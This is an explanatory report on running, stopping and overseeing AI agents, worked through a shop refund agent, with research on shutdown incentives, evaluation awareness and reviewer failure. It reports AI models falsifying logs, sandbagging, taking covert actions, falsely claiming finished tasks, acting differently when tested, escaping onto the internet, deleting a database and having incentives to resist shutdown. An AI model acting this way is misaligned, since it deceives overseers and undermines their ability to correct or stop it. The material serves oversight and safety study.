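An agent that approves every request gets a rating of 5. Training for higher ratings therefore rewards the agent for giving money away, while the shop's satisfaction figures improve.

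Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users. VentureBeat reports a critic's argument that training on human approval had made GPT-4o so good at pleasing people that they later campaigned against its retirement. This may be true of some users, though people also protest when a company withdraws an ordinary product they like. In any case, a refund agent should learn from clerks' independent decisions, and customer ratings should be used separately to measure politeness and speed.

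### Systems that confirm their own errors

A system can also change the events it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on data the model helped produce.

Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise while that model is in use. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a case Z, its *performative risk* is

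PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

Retraining doesn't minimise this quantity. It takes the data from the current model, θₜ, and finds the settings that fit them best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can also stand for two groups of borrowers. Let X be +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The model predicts a default rate of ½ + θX, and the actual rate is

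½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is the original difference between the groups and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence on the outcome. With squared error as the loss, the best fit to data collected under θₜ is

θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ.

Repeated retraining settles at the point where θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε).

With μ = 0.1, the groups would default at rates of 60% and 40% if the model had no influence. With ε = 0.3, retraining moves θ from 0.1 to 0.13, then 0.139, and finally about 0.143. The bank then predicts default rates of 64.3% and 35.7%, and observes those same rates. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, although the bank has widened the gap between the groups from 20 to almost 29 percentage points.

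Minimising the performative risk would give θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), here 0.25, and widen the gap further. Outcomes far from 50% are easier to predict, so a model can reduce its error by pushing people towards the extremes.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data change only slightly when the model changes. Otherwise it may never converge. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the theory to models that strongly influence their data. If the data contain a signal that does not depend on the model, suitably restrained retraining converges on the direction of that signal. For generative models that learn from their own output, a result in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) guarantees convergence if the share of generated data is small enough. But these theorems concern stability, and the bank's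 model is already stable at 64.3%.

The bank could measure how much of the gap it has caused by offering a small random group of applicants the same interest rate whatever the model predicts. If the refund agent treats earlier refusals as a sign of fraud, one mistaken refusal makes the next more likely, so clerks who review its decisions should not see the customer's record of refusals. Someone should also approve each round of retraining. Retraining runs continuously and automatically at the highest of the five maturity levels that Jönsson and colleagues adopt from Microsoft, and either kind of feedback loop could then repeat many times before anyone checked.

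### Change against assurance

Suppose staff review 6,000 of the agent's decisions in a month and find 60 errors. They can be fairly confident that the true error rate is between 0.8% and 1.3%, but only for the version they reviewed. Each correction makes this evidence less relevant. If the shop preserves the evidence by making no more corrections, the faults it knows about remain.

The most direct approach is to test again after every change. If each version needs five days of reviews, the shop can release about one change a week. Engineers who rewrite the instructions daily will replace each version before anyone knows how good it is. They can combine several changes in one release, but if errors then rise, it is harder to tell which change caused them.

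Another answer is to approve a range of changes in advance, as the American rules for medical devices and the EU's AI Act allow. The shop might test the agent with spending limits of €20, €50 and €100 and let staff choose any limit in between. This is reasonable if the agent behaves much the same at the untested limits as at the tested ones. Model versions don't meet that condition. In the study by Yu and colleagues, three successive versions of the Qwen model agreed exactly with human graders in 48%, 15% and 56% of cases under one set of instructions. A policy that approved "any newer version" in advance would have allowed the drop to 15%.

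The shop can also freeze the system. Qin and colleagues compared this with two ways of upgrading. When every new version went live immediately, the robot completed 73% of its tasks by the last round, but 60% of the activations were unsafe. It completed 67% with staged checks and 66% with no upgrades, both without unsafe activations. The gap between 73% and 67% could be due to chance. Freezing was therefore as safe as staged upgrading in this simulation, with little loss of performance. In a real shop, however, customers find new tricks and suppliers retire models, so a frozen system gets worse and eventually stops working.

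The best policy for the refund agent probably combines three rules. Staff may tighten permissions within a tested range at any time. Every other change gets a new test and a staged release. The shop also freezes the agent for a few weeks before Christmas, when it has no spare staff for extra reviews.

### Why rollback may fail

A rollback restores the old software, but the data may have changed in the meantime. Suppose the new version has run for four days and stores the reason for each refund as a code, while the old version can only read a sentence. After the rollback, the old version can't read any claim from those four days. Engineers can avoid this by storing the reason in both forms until the release is complete, and by rehearsing the rollback with data that the new version has written.

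The supplier may also have retired the old model, in which case the shop cannot return to it. Even if the model is still available, the connection to it may have changed. Anthropic's recent models reject requests that change "temperature", a setting for how much the output varies, so an old version of an agent that still changes it will get an error. Returning to an older model also loses the newer one's improvements. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7% of the judgements, but moving back broke 21.8%.

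Rolling back a system does not reverse refunds already paid or emails already sent. People also adapt to the new version while it is running. Clerks, for example, may have stopped checking photographs because the new version did it for them.

In Qin and colleagues' simulation, about one rollback in five failed to restore a safe, working state, even though the researchers controlled everything. A rollback can also make matters worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The shop should therefore keep measuring after a rollback, as it would after any other change.

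Rollback helps only if the last change caused the fault. When customers discovered the wording that got nearly any claim approved, nobody had changed the agent, and the previous version might have been just as easy to fool. Until its engineers find a fix, the shop has to restrict the agent's permissions or stop it and have clerks handle the claims.

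## How a running system is stopped and restarted

To stop the refund agent, staff have to cut off every route through which it can act, in an order that lets them find out afterwards what it did. Ending its program takes about a second, but refunds it has already ordered may still go out, and a copy on another server may keep working. The server may also start the program again, because engineers often set servers to restart programs that crash.

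### What a stop has to reach

| Part of the agent | What happens if staff miss it | How staff stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Running program | It decides new claims | End it and turn off automatic restarts |
| Copies | A second copy, or a helper agent that the first one started, carries on | Look for every program that uses the agent's identity |
| Credentials, meaning its passwords and digital keys | Any program that holds a key can order refunds | Cancel the keys at the payment service |
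| Network access | The agent reaches a service that nobody had listed | Block its connections, including the one to the model |
| Queued actions | Refunds that the agent has ordered go out later | Freeze the queue |
| Work handed to other systems | A courier collects a parcel, or another agent emails the customer | Cancel each job with whoever received it |

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. A shop that uses the agent might control only the connections, while a cloud company, the model's developer and an electricity supplier control the rest. A halt at any one place is incomplete. If the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program can still carry out instructions it has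 already received. If the shop cuts off one tool, the program may try another. A power cut does not recall emails already sent, and it may destroy the logs.

The software around a model can also switch to another supplier's model if the first supplier cuts the connection, according to Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida quoted in USA Today. Nguyen adds that this software can be as short as 20 or 30 lines and can run anywhere, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that it stops.

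A company's own agent is easier to stop than a program whose location nobody knows, because a model cannot send money by itself. It produces a request, which a program with access to the payment account must carry out. If the company cancels the agent's key, the payment service rejects the request whichever model wrote it. Cancelling credentials is therefore usually the most valuable step, although the agent can still do harm through any service that doesn't require a key.

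### The sequence of a stop

Fully stopping and restarting a system takes eight steps: detecting the fault, deciding to act, revoking access, halting the program, preserving the logs, repairing the effects, switching to the fallback and restarting. Some steps can overlap. For instance, a hospital should have staff ready to take over before it halts a system that monitors patients.

A named person needs to be responsible for the decision to stop a running system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a typical AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. The documents mentioned an authority to pause, restrict or reroute AI systems inside the company but did not identify who held it. They named someone who could expand the use of a system but no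 one who could reduce it. Developers may have filled these gaps internally, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders can't tell.

Whoever receives an order to stop also has to check that it is genuine. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Software outside the agent should verify who gave the order before carrying it out. Otherwise a criminal could use the stop procedure to take over the agent, or to close the shop's refund desk just before Christmas.

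The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim recommendations on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately and, when necessary, cut both its network access and its connection to the model. They should give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials limited to its task, and name a person responsible for its operation. In May 2026, the NCSC had already advised organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who may shut it down, according to CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security*.

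If the refund agent uses a clerk's login, the shop cannot lock out the agent without locking out the clerk, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them approved a refund. Expiry matters because some services accept a cancelled key until it expires. If the key lasts five minutes, the agent can use it for at most five minutes after the shop cancels it.

Staff must then choose between two kinds of halt. Safety standards for machinery distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. An agent that is sending bank details to strangers needs an immediate halt. If the agent is only granting refunds too generously, it can finish the payment it is working on and accept no new claims, which leaves fewer refunds in an uncertain state. A controlled stop works only if the agent's program behaves properly, so it needs a time limit, after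 which the server ends the program anyway.

The logs should be on a system the agent cannot alter, and staff should copy them before reinstalling anything. If it is safe to do so, staff should also save the program's working memory, which disappears when the program ends and may hold the only record of the step it was on.

To repair the effects, staff compare the agent's log with the payment service's own records and decide whether to leave, cancel or make up for each action. Some actions cannot be reversed. In a note of 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, discussed a personal AI assistant that could not undo what it had done after booking gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removing another customer from a waiting list.

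Perez suggests building in a delay before risky actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted data recoverable. If the shop holds every refund above €100 for two hours, staff who stop the agent within that time can cancel the bad ones. But honest customers also have to wait two hours for these refunds.

The fallback can provide less than normal service. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service without AI, enough to assess urgent patients, authorise payments or supply water. The fallback should not rely on the system that has stopped. Gartner's *First Take* advises companies to plan for a government order that forces their AI supplier offline. A second agent that uses the same supplier's model would then be useless, but the shop's four clerks could carry on.

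### The arithmetic of delay

The work that remains after a stop depends mostly on how fast the agent was acting and how long the stop took:

actions to check or undo = actions per minute × total delay in minutes + queued actions.

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent take 50 actions a minute. Staff need 30 minutes from the first faulty action to a complete halt, and 200 actions in the queue go through anyway. The shop then has to check

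50 × 30 + 200 = 1,700 actions.

If the payment system had capped the agent at 10 actions a minute, the figure would be

10 × 30 + 200 = 500.

At four minutes per check, four clerks would need about three and a half working days to check 1,700 actions and about one day to check 500. The cap causes little disruption in normal operation if the shop sets it just above the usual rate. Even 10,000 claims a day average only about seven a minute, although a busy hour may exceed the limit and leave some customers waiting.

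Thirty minutes is not an unusually long delay. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a developer's controls, found a 30-minute monitoring delay, and questioned whether it was short enough given how fast agents act. They concluded that a correct intervention can be ineffective because it comes too late. Alex Goryachev reports on his website that OpenAI told Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert. An organisation with both delays, one after the other, would have 3,200 actions to check in the example without a cap.

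OpenAI aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automatic shutdown avoids the delay of verifying an alarm first, but every false alarm then interrupts the business. A compromise is to let software pause the agent at once while a person checks the alarm. If the pause takes effect after five minutes, the shop has 450 actions to check even without a cap, and a false alarm stops the agent only for as long as the person needs to check it.

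This formula, like the earlier one for losses, is little help when a single action does all the damage. TechInformed's *AI kill switch misses the point* mentions an agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, before anyone could have stopped it.

### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* that the term "kill switch" makes stopping a machine sound purely technical. In his theory, any arrangement for stopping a machine has to specify four things: what can be interrupted and at what risk (*technical affordances*), who may interrupt it (*interruption authority*), what evidence justifies a stop (*epistemic triggers*), and whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute a stop (*epistemic standing*).

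He applies these questions to four types of system, which he calls paradigms.

| | What can be interrupted | Who may stop it | What evidence justifies it | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, immediately and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard that people can see | Any bystander's |
| Process plant | The process, in a fixed order | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Measurements that cross preset limits | Trained operators' and officials' |
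| Railway | A train, in coordination with others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also act on their own | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Parts of the system, at several places | Developer, deployer and infrastructure companies, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement, on evidence the system may corrupt | Divided among developer, deployer and users |

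People may fail to press a working stop button in an emergency. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign led to the faster response, but a shift leader who has never practised stopping the refund agent may well hesitate as the first riders did.

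At a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent, so the law leaves shutdown to trained operators. They may still misread the evidence. In 2014, control room staff at a DuPont factory in Texas blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with water in the pipes, and four workers died in a release of toxic gas. California has since tried to bring more people's knowledge into the decision at oil refineries by letting any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge order one. A shop that uses an AI system could likewise let any clerk recommend stopping it and the shift leader order the stop.

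Railways had to coordinate stops because a stopped train endangers the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stopped train to go back at least three quarters of a mile along the line and place small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who heard one explode had to stop, then proceed with caution, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. NIST's October practices apply similar reasoning to an AI agent whose monitor has stopped reporting.

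When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so that people can get out safely. In 2013 a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, noticed little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed down to the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but no one had told them so. People who try to stop an agent need confirmation that their request has registered, or they may pull out cables and destroy the logs.

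Agents have all the difficulties of the other three, and they may also act to prevent the stop. Perez mainly concludes that different companies often hold the authority, knowledge and technical control needed for a stop. His four questions are a useful test of a company's plan because an incomplete answer to any one of them can make the other answers useless. They matter less for a simple agent that one company runs on its own servers, because a one-page policy can answer them all.

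### Safe states and conditions for restarting

A stopped system can be more dangerous than a running one. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train with 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions required. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. As *The Law of Stop* recounts, regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

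The refund agent might have a similar weakness. Suppose it blocks suspicious payments for an hour at a time and keeps renewing the blocks. If staff halt it, the blocks expire and the money goes out. Engineers should list everything that depends on the agent running and test what happens when it stops. The agent is in a safe state when its keys no longer work, the blocks hold without it, and every unfinished refund has gone through, been cancelled or been added to a clerk's list.

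Aviation has the clearest model for restarting. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, authorities grounded the aircraft within days, before anyone had established the cause. China acted first, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed two days later. An immediate halt would not have been safe for aircraft already in the air, so the FAA let them continue to their next planned landing. It set no date for the return to service, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

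An organisation doesn't always need to know the full cause of a fault before it restarts a system. In 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. It let operators fly the plane again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method and proved that they had removed the danger, without waiting for the accident investigation to finish. The shop's policy requires engineers to find the cause of a real fault before a restart, but it could allow a similar exception. If nobody knows why the agent misreads photographs, the shop can send all claims with photographs to clerks and let the agent handle the rest.

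Engineers can keep a restarted agent from paying the same refund twice by giving each refund a unique number that the payment service accepts only once. Before the restart, staff should also account for everything in the queue, issue new keys and test the stop procedure on the repaired version, because the repair may have disabled it without anyone noticing.

### Why a system might avoid a stop

A system that is rewarded for finishing tasks receives no reward while it is halted. If it can influence whether it is halted, avoiding a halt may increase its reward, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. Some AI theorists think this incentive applies generally to systems that pursue goals, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the system is running.

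Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for programs that learn from rewards. Suppose a learning agent can choose between large claims, worth 10 points each, and small ones, worth 7. Staff interrupt half of the large claims and make the agent wait, which earns it nothing. Some learning methods value a choice by what actually follows it, here

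0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points.

The agent then prefers small claims and has in effect learned to avoid its overseers. Other methods, such as Q-learning, value a choice by the best action available afterwards, whatever the staff forced the agent to do, so they still value the large claims at 10 points. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that interruptions don't change the behaviour it finally learns. Sarsa, a related method that learns from what actually follows, lacks this property but gains it with a small modification.

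The proof assumes that rewards are limited in size and that there are a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The agent must also keep trying every action indefinitely, so interruptions may become more frequent only if they still allow this. The result describes what the agent learns in the long run and does not guarantee good behaviour before then. It also excludes irreversible acts, such as destroying the stop button. An agent built on a language model is even further from these conditions, because it can read about a planned halt and take it into account before anyone has interrupted it.

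Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) restates the problem for agents with stable preferences. According to *The Law of Stop*, it proves three theorems showing that agents that meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button, or to get it pressed, even when they lose something by doing so. Patience, which makes an agent useful, can strengthen this tendency. Suppose an agent loses five points today by blocking the button and gains one point for each day it stays on. An agent that considers only the next three days will leave the button alone, but one that considers the next thirty will block it.

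Alessio Benavoli and two colleagues proved in 2025 that no finite penalty can express the rule that an agent must never disobey a stop order. If the penalty is 1,000 points and each refund earns one, for example, the agent gains by disobeying when that allows at least 1,001 more refunds. The order would have to take absolute priority over every other goal. Vincent Conitzer instead proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. While it is too weak to achieve that, it does useful work as a secondary goal. If it becomes strong enough to escape its controls, it shuts itself down. His guarantee depends on developers then not building anything stronger, which is a lot to expect of competing companies.

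These arguments concern idealised agents, and only experiments can show how often real models behave this way. Whatever the experiments show, a deployer's stop should work through keys, connections and servers that the agent cannot change, so that the agent's preferences don't matter.

### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters of a legal duty to maintain a way of stopping AI systems cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, notes that the agents were active on the internet for four days and would have committed a felony had they been human. But the incident is a better argument for monitoring than for a kill switch, because a switch is of little use until someone knows which system to switch off. *The Law of Stop* recounts that Hugging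 Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents.

Companies' incentives are a stronger argument for legislation. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that a company that shuts down a data centre interrupts service for every customer there and may face claims for damages. If the company isn't liable for the harm it causes by leaving the system running, it may be rational not to press the switch. A law that requires a switch should therefore also make companies liable for failing to use it. Vermeer is more sceptical about putting officials in charge, because a stop has to be fast and well-founded, and the operator is usually better placed to achieve both.

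Others would rather limit what agents can do in the first place. TechInformed argues that excessive permissions cause many failures and that people cannot intervene in real time, as the nine-second deletion showed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's August advice includes running riskier agents in isolation, blocking network connections by default and not relying on the safeguards built into a model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, suggests considering alternatives to an agent for repetitive tasks, or eliminating tasks of little value.

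This is the right priority for irreversible actions, but it cannot replace a stop. The refund agent needs permission to pay refunds, and customers can word their requests so that it pays refunds it shouldn't without exceeding that permission. Isolation can fail too, since the NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. In the delay formula, tighter permissions reduce the number of actions and the harm each can do, while a good stop procedure shortens the delay. A company needs both, and it can usually start with permissions because they are cheaper and work before anyone has noticed a fault.

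The most serious objection to kill switches is that shutting down a whole system can do more harm than the fault itself. The same model may answer customers in one company and look for security holes in another. Derek Bambauer, also a law professor at the University of Florida, warned in USA Today that a kill switch could deprive society of AI's help against cyberattacks. Perez imagines an agent diverting electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, and people would still be without water for days.

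Such costs can last, as an earlier stop in the United States shows. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court objected to a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" that treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government soon issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

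These drawbacks are a good reason to require a narrow stop as well as a broad one, but not to do without a stop. Perez proposes that an emergency order identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows a new need, and set conditions for resuming. If one customer's agent is attacking other companies, the developer should first suspend that customer's access. It should stop the model for everyone only if the attack continues by other routes or the fault lies in the model.

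## What controlled experiments show

Anyone who measures, changes and stops an AI system assumes that tests predict how the system will behave in use, human reviewers catch its mistakes, engineers can correct one fault without creating another, and the system stops when told to. Experiments only partly support each assumption. The results on human reviewers are the most worrying for an ordinary deployer.

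### Tests as a guide to behaviour in use

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers often measure it by reading the *chain of thought*, the working notes that many models write before they answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a stage of OpenAI o3's training that rewarded the model for solving hard tasks and came before any safety training. They gave successive versions of the model *alignment tests*, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. More recent training runs also made models reason more about who might be grading or watching them.

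A model's awareness that it is being tested can change what it does. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint experiment with the research organisation Apollo Research, in which the researchers edited a model's chain of thought and counted *covert actions*, where the model withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. But awareness does not guarantee good behaviour. In many of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, the rate of bad actions stayed high or rose while the model reasoned more and more about oversight.

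A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer compares how often its model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use, but warns that not mentioning a test is not evidence that the model is unaware of it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a test that tempts o3 to falsify a log. They found that the share of runs in which o3 wrote about oversight in its reasoning fell from 54.9% at the end of early training to 2.7% at release. They cannot yet tell whether o3 stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

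One way around the problem is to build tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They took conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the next model write a new one. AI graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on real conversations. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures, but made those for earlier releases retrospectively.

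When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only some of these kinds of misbehaviour. On those, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is close to chance.

The forecasts did less well when compared with the simple assumption that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, mainly because many rates had barely changed since the previous version. They also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as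 high.

Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between their test environment and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is a good argument for shadow running, which tests a new version inside the deployer's own software. But a shadow run cannot make a payment, so it cannot test how the agent handles the reply.

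Tests built from real conversations were also much harder to recognise than conventional ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs in every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for simulated ones was within a factor of 2.6 of that. It would therefore be better for a shop to build its test cases from real refund claims, with personal details removed, than to invent them.

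The figures may not apply to the shop's agent, because the main analysis excluded business accounts and the interface through which companies connect their own software to a model. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour also varied more during the life of one version than between one version and the next. OpenAI was changing the model's instructions during that time, which may explain some of the variation, but deployers face such changes too.

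### Human reviewers

Many policies rely on a person to approve what an AI system proposes, but people are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These results show that expertise only partly protects against automation bias, but they do not predict error rates in hospitals, because the suggestions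 did not come from a real product and few clinics would keep one that was wrong so often.

Agents are harder to supervise because they hand over finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so an organisation would learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

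Skill at the underlying task mattered more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing it.

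Participants' vigilance seems to have faded quickly. They found a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. If the pattern holds, a clerk who has just caught a bad refund will check the next claim carefully but soon go back to skimming.

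Better displays can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. Some requests looked harmless but would have broken the user's instructions because of what the agent had done earlier. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient after filling it with data that the user had forbidden it to share. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made twelve decisions.

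| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

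Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. A redesign can also mislead reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

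Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, a far higher share than under normal conditions. Suppose the shop's agent submits 1,000 requests a day and ten are unsafe. At the rates in the table, reviewers with the short description would let through five or six of the unsafe requests. Reviewers with the best display would let through two or three, but they would also refuse about 140 harmless requests instead of 82 and take about nine hours instead of four and a half. The shop's reviewers might also be worse than the study's volunteers at spotting unsafe requests, because people who see one unsafe request in a hundred have less reason to stay alert.

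Another approach is for users to decide in advance what an assistant may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, and a second relied on another model to review them. The third group wrote standing rules that allowed certain kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, forbade them, or required the assistant to ask first.

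The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that decided on each action individually (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. About 60% of the excessive actions went through, nine tenths of them with a person's approval. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the result. It is still a reason for caution in a shop whose policy is mainly "ask a clerk first".

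Time pressure affects reviewers in different ways. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, time pressure made participants rely more on the AI's suggestions, although there were few clear cases of automation bias and AI help generally improved their work. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a driving simulator experiment, people who had to decide within half a second followed the car's advice more often when it concerned avoiding a collision, but became too cautious when it concerned overtaking or choosing a route.

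Both experiments shortened the time for a single decision rather than testing people on a long queue, so they reveal little about how carefully a clerk reads the 200th claim of the day. However, software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe giving up on reviews because of fatigue and overload.

Encouraging people to override the system more often is not a solution in itself, because an override helps only if the reviewer has information that the system lacks. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) studied people who could revise their answers after seeing advice that was correct 85% of the time. Concern about how they would appear to others reduced how often they followed the advice by 4.5 percentage points. The answers they substituted were correct only about 25% of the time, and their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 points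 to 78.2%.

### Corrections and their side effects

OpenAI and Apollo Research also tried to train covert behaviour out of o3 by teaching it to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI then tested the trained model on conversations representative of real use, where the usual problem is a false claim to have finished a task. Deception in these conversations fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

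OpenAI measured the two results with different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the training also made the model more aware of being tested, and that awareness alone reduces covert actions, so part of the thirtyfold improvement may disappear outside the tests.

Training can also reduce one fault while worsening another. Between the early stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and the release of o3, the rate of bad actions in the log-falsification test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether the model deliberately performs badly to avoid unwelcome consequences, the rate rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Averaging the two results would show a large improvement and hide the increase in the second test.

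*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), tested whether AI agents can find ways to correct known failures by themselves. It covered ten failures, including deception, invented claims and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, wrote training programs and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if they were no longer making progress.

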